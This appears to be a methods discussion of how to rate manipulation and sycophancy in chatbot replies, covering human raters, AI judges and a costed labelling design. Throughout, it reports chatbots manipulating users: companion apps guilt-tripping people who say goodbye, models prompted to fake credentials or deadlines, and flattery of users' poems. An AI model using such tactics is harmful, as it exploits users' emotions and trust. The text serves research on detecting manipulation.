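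The annotators used the scale very differently. Some gave totals from 0 to 120, while most of the AI judge's totals fell between 20 and 40. Yue and colleagues therefore standardised each person's scores, as Benton and Gallacher did with examiners' marks. The standardised scores correlated .46 with the AI judge's, so the two shared about 21% of their variance. This correlation does not measure how well the annotators agreed with each other.

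Standardising was reasonable here because each annotator scored 240 dialogues with the same mix of chatbots and scenario types. But it also removes the absolute level of the ratings, so a score of 0 means "average for this annotator", whether that person found nearly everything manipulative or hardly anything. Standardised ratings, like scores from paired comparisons, have no natural zero.

The overall level of the AI judge's scores is also hard to interpret. Its instructions were not to give a 0 "lightly" and to score even very subtle signs. It also saw the chatbot's private reasoning, which a user would not see, so a high score may partly reflect a plan that hardly shows in the reply. The judge's total scores correlated at −.89 with how well the user resisted, but this is weak evidence that they capture real influence, because GPT-4o played the user and the same AI judge scored both the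 manipulation and the resistance.

### Narrow categories

Researchers can ask whether a reply does one particular thing, rather than how manipulative it is. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) took this approach to companion apps' replies when users say goodbye. They counted a reply as manipulative if it followed a clear farewell, used an emotional appeal to try to override the user's wish to leave, and fit one of six categories, such as implying that the user was leaving too soon or hinting at something they would miss.

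"Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions" examines how six apps reply when users say goodbye, using 200 farewells from each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative. The sixth, a wellness app, had no manipulative replies. Two coders labeled the replies, and their agreement ranged from an alpha of .91 to 1.00, depending on the app.

The alphas probably overstate how well other people would agree, because the two coders co-wrote the paper and built the categories themselves. The percentages also cover only replies on which both coders agreed. Other studies still suggest that narrow questions improve agreement. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), two annotators reached a kappa of .91 on whether a reply contained an explicit apology, but only .54 on a subtler label for the outcome of the disputed claim. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and an AI judge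 agreed in 86.7% of cases on whether a reply was an instance of one named violation, with a kappa of .71, and people agreed with each other about as well.

A long list of specific labels lacks this advantage. When Shen and colleagues' annotators named the tactic used in each turn, their alpha was only .47, close to Khanna and colleagues' figure for twelve labels. Deciding whether a reply contains a false deadline is easier than deciding whether to label it intimidation or rationalisation.

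Narrow categories miss tactics that nobody listed, and they count mild and severe cases alike. "You're leaving already?" and "No, you're not going" each count as one manipulative farewell. Categories also don't show how well a tactic works. In one of De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, people stayed 98 seconds on average after the chatbot said it had one more thing to tell them, compared with 16 seconds after a neutral goodbye. In another, readers found that message more manipulative than a neutral one, but were no more inclined to quit the app or criticise it. They reacted much more strongly to a message in which the chatbot grabbed the user by the arm, although that tactic had kept people for only 63 seconds.

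### Ranking three replies

Eshuijs and colleagues asked people to compare replies directly. They wrote 40 questions for each of 13 kinds of manipulation, such as false credentials, artificial time pressure and cherry-picked evidence. A small open model from Google, Gemma 2 2B, answered each question once normally and once with instructions to manipulate subtly. For a third reply, the researchers kept the manipulative instructions but added a "steering vector", a fixed change to the model's internal activity that pushes it towards honesty.

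Three annotators judged the three replies to each of 130 questions, ten per category. They read the replies in random order and picked the most and the least manipulative. This is best–worst scaling with sets of three, so the two picks give a complete ranking.

In four categories, the normal and manipulative replies did not differ as intended, because some normal replies already contained the manipulation and some manipulative ones were too subtle to notice. Eshuijs and colleagues dropped these categories. In the other nine, 77% of individual ratings rated the reply written to manipulate as more manipulative than the normal one. Yet Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters, was only .23 for the rankings and close to zero for single choices, such as which of those two replies was more manipulative.

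The percentage and alpha answer different questions. The percentage shows whether the instructions generally made replies more manipulative, while alpha for the choice between the two replies shows whether raters agree about which questions are exceptions. In its simplest form, alpha is approximately

alpha = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Across all 13 categories, annotators picked the reply written to manipulate in 72% of ratings. Two annotators who each picked that reply 72% of the time, regardless of the question, would agree in 60% of cases (.72² + .28²). The actual annotators agreed in 59%, so alpha is about zero. When one annotator picked the normal reply, another was no more likely than usual to pick it too.

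Eshuijs and colleagues also report that annotators found the manipulative reply worse 92% of the time in the nine categories. This is a share of questions decided by majority vote, while the 77% is a share of individual ratings. Two extreme cases show how the figures fit together:

| | Raters always agree with each other | Raters differ at random | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual ratings for the manipulative reply | 77% | 77% | 77% |
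| Questions with a majority for it | 77% | 87% | 92% |
| Alpha for the two-way choice | 1 | 0 | about 0 |

If dissent were spread randomly across questions, the chance that at least two of three raters pick the manipulative reply would be .77³ + 3 × .77² × .23 = 87%. This is higher than the 77% for individual raters because a lone dissenter is outvoted. If the dissent had been concentrated on certain questions, alpha would have been high, but the majority figure would have fallen to 77%. The gap between 87% and 92% is about five of the 90 questions, which could easily be chance.

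Even the alpha of .23 for rankings may contain little information about individual questions. If each reply is an item ranked from 1 to 3, raters would reach an alpha of about .22 if they shared only a 77% tendency to rank the manipulative reply above each of the others. There was some agreement beyond this tendency, however. Majority votes matched an AI judge's verdicts on 84% of questions without a tie, compared with the 77% expected by chance.

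The annotators' choices therefore support the claim that the instructions worked, but they are a poor guide to which of two particular replies is worse. Comparisons of persuasiveness follow a similar pattern. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people agreed on the more persuasive argument only 56% of the time, but an AI judge matched the majority 72% of the time.

No one in Eshuijs and colleagues' experiment rated the manipulativeness of replies one at a time, so the experiment doesn't show whether paired comparisons work better than single ratings for human raters. Their experiments with AI judges come closer to testing this.

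### When a reference helps an AI judge

An AI judge scored each reply from 0 to 10 for manipulation, first alone and then beside the honesty-steered version of the same reply. Only the original reply's score counted. In the second format, the judge still gave an absolute score but could compare the two versions.

One question was whether a "growth mindset" is the key to professional success. The manipulative reply cited a survey in which 92% of experts supposedly agreed that it was crucial. GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest judge, scored this reply 2 on its own and 7 alongside the more balanced normal reply. The normal reply's score rose only from 1 to 2.

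Eshuijs and colleagues measured success by the probability that a randomly chosen manipulative reply scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The reference raised the average over the nine categories from .893 to .946 for GPT-4.1 and from .859 to .929 for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

They ran the same test for sycophancy with comments on 300 poems. The model either had to answer objectively or heard from the user, "I really like this poem." The next table separates the pairs that each judge had misranked without a reference from those it had ranked correctly:

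| Test | Judge | Misranked pairs: alone, with reference | Correctly ranked pairs: alone, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | GPT-4.1-nano | .49, .63 | .98, .79 |
| Manipulation | GPT-4.1-mini | .45, .77 | .95, .96 |
| Manipulation | GPT-4.1 | .49, .82 | .93, .95 |
| Manipulation | Claude 3.5 Haiku | .44, .81 | .95, .96 |
| Sycophancy | GPT-4.1-nano | .49, .82 | .95, .89 |
| Sycophancy | GPT-4.1-mini | .49, .67 | .98, .89 |
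| Sycophancy | GPT-4.1 | .50, .59 | .97, .92 |
| Sycophancy | Claude 3.5 Haiku | .45, .67 | .97, .94 |

The reference helped every judge with the pairs it had misranked. On manipulation, it hurt only the weakest judge, GPT-4.1-nano, whose overall result fell from .813 to .730 because it lost more on easy pairs than it gained on hard ones. On sycophancy, the reference made every judge worse on easy pairs. GPT-4.1-nano still improved overall, from .709 to .848, because it had misranked more than half the pairs. GPT-4.1 had misranked only 14 of 300, so it had little room to improve, and its result fell from .957 to .907.

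The gains on misranked pairs are partly an artefact. Eshuijs and colleagues selected these pairs because the judge had made a mistake, and a second attempt would tend to look better even without any help. But they also tested other references on all the pairs, and the content of the second reply mattered:

| What GPT-4.1 saw beside the reply | Overall result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | .846 |
| Another reply to the same prompt | .778 |
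| A reply to a prompt that also asked for honesty | .876 |
| The honesty-steered reply | .911 |

Showing the judge a second reply that was no more honest than the first made its judgments worse, so comparison does not always help. When both replies are equally manipulative, both may look normal. The steered replies often contained "I am an AI" and the manipulative ones never did, so the judge may have responded partly to the missing disclaimer.

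These judges date from 2024 and 2025. In a newer test, *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) gave judges a reference answer while they scored replies for general quality from 1 to 5. Across 11 open models, the scores matched people's preferences on an average of 73.6% of pairs, up from 67.8% without references. This result supports using references, but it is only weak evidence about judging manipulation. Stronger judges probably benefit less from references, if Eshuijs and colleagues' results on easy pairs apply more broadly.

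### Recovering an absolute level

Paired-comparison scores have no absolute zero, and one remedy is to include anchor items. If a new reply scores 0.6 above an anchor that experts consider just barely manipulative, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that raters would pick the new reply as more manipulative in 65% of comparisons between the two. Researchers have to check the anchors rather than rely on the instructions used to produce them, because in the four categories that Eshuijs and colleagues discarded, some of the replies that were supposed to be honest were already manipulative.

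Another remedy is to let raters answer "neither is manipulative". A tie means only that the two replies are equally manipulative, so it can also describe two highly manipulative ones. Offering either option reduces the number of clear choices. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people comparing the quality of answers called them equally good in 39 of 96 cases. The share of ties probably depends on how the option is worded. For example, one prompt for AI judges in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) allows a tie only if the replies are "truly indistinguishable".

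Researchers can also ask for a yes-or-no label on each reply before any comparisons. They then estimate how the labels depend on the comparison scores:

log-odds of "yes" = slope × (score − threshold)

The threshold is the score at which half the raters would call a reply manipulative. If the threshold is 0.8 and the slope is 1, a reply with a score of 2.2 has log-odds of 1.4, so about 80% of raters would call it manipulative. Subtracting 0.8 from every score gives the scale a meaningful zero, the point where raters are evenly split. That point still depends on the definition of manipulation the raters used, and a stricter definition would move it.

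### A labelling design for 200 dialogues

Suppose a team wants to place 200 chatbot dialogues on a scale of manipulativeness. It adds ten anchors, five harmless and five manipulative. It recruits 30 raters, gives them one definition with examples, and pays them $12 an hour, the rate Shen and colleagues paid.

Eshuijs and colleagues estimated 23 to 33 minutes for 15 sets of three short replies, or 31 to 44 seconds per reply. A dialogue of several turns takes longer, so this budget allows 1.5 minutes to label one and 3 minutes to compare two:

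| Step | Judgments | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no labels, three per dialogue | 630 | 15.75 | $189 |
| Comparisons, ten per dialogue | 2,100 | 105 | $1,260 |
| Repeated comparisons | 210 | 10.5 | $126 |
| Total | 2,940 | 131.25 | $1,575 |

Each rater gives 21 labels, makes 70 comparisons and repeats seven of them, which takes about four hours and 20 minutes over several sessions. The labels come first because seeing dialogues in pairs could change what raters consider manipulative. The cost excludes training and the recruitment company's fees.

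The software picks most pairs at random and shows each dialogue on the left about half the time. To collect repeated comparisons, the raters form three groups of ten, and everyone in a group compares the same seven pairs. They compare these pairs again a few days later, with the sides swapped for half of the pairs. The team can then estimate how often raters disagree with each other, how often they contradict themselves and whether they favour one side. An AI judge would see every pair in both orders, which would take 4,200 prompts for the main comparisons.

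Each dialogue appears about 20 times, which is usually enough for essays, but subtle manipulation may need more. Eshuijs and colleagues' 77% corresponds to a gap of only 1.21 between manipulative and normal replies on the Bradley–Terry scale. If half the dialogues were at each of these two levels, the scores would have a true variance of 0.365. Twenty appearances would leave an error variance of about 0.234, so

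reliability = 0.365 / (0.365 + 0.234) = .61

Reaching a reliability of .80 would take about 51 appearances per dialogue, or 5,355 comparisons, and would raise the cost from $1,260 to about $3,200. Real dialogues probably vary more than this, which would increase reliability. A sensible plan is to analyse the first 2,100 comparisons and buy more only if the scores from two halves of the raters disagree.

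The team could save money by comparing only the dialogues that at least one rater labelled manipulative. With 90 such dialogues and the ten anchors, the team would need 1,000 comparisons and 100 repeats, and the whole project would cost $849. The threshold would be less certain, though, because most of the dialogues below it would be missing from the comparisons.

### Replies to different prompts

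Replies to different prompts are harder to compare than replies to the same prompt, because the users' situations also differ. If one chatbot urges a user to buy a watch today and another tells a lonely user that nobody else understands them, a rater has to decide whether the second user's vulnerability makes the reply more manipulative. Raters who disagree about this may rank the replies differently even if they judge the tactics the same way.

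Eshuijs and colleagues' annotators compared replies only within each question, so their data form 130 separate sets of three. Because nothing links the sets, the rankings alone cannot show whether a reply to one question is more manipulative than a reply to another. The design for 200 dialogues therefore needs comparisons across prompts, and its instructions should state whether raters should consider a user's vulnerability. Even for replies to the same question, agreement was only moderate (kappa = .41) in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), which named the dimension to compare, randomised the order and allowed ties.

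If the team only wants to know which chatbots are more manipulative, it can compare just the dialogues that share a prompt. Suppose the 200 dialogues come from five chatbots that each handled the same 40 prompts. Each prompt gives ten pairs, and three raters per pair make 1,200 comparisons, which cost $720. If a dialogue's score is the chatbot's usual level plus the effect of the prompt, the prompt's effect cancels within each pair, just as a rater's habit does. The analyst then estimates five scores instead of 200, so each one is much more precise. However, this assumes that chatbots differ by the same amount on every prompt. Akbulut and colleagues found that manipulation differed between conversations about public policy, finance and health. In Yue and colleagues' dialogues, chatbots offering emotional support relied more on flattery and dependency, while those giving advice on purchases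 or life plans relied more on fabrication and false authority. A chatbot could therefore be the most manipulative of the five on one topic and the least on another, and the team would then need a separate scale for each topic.
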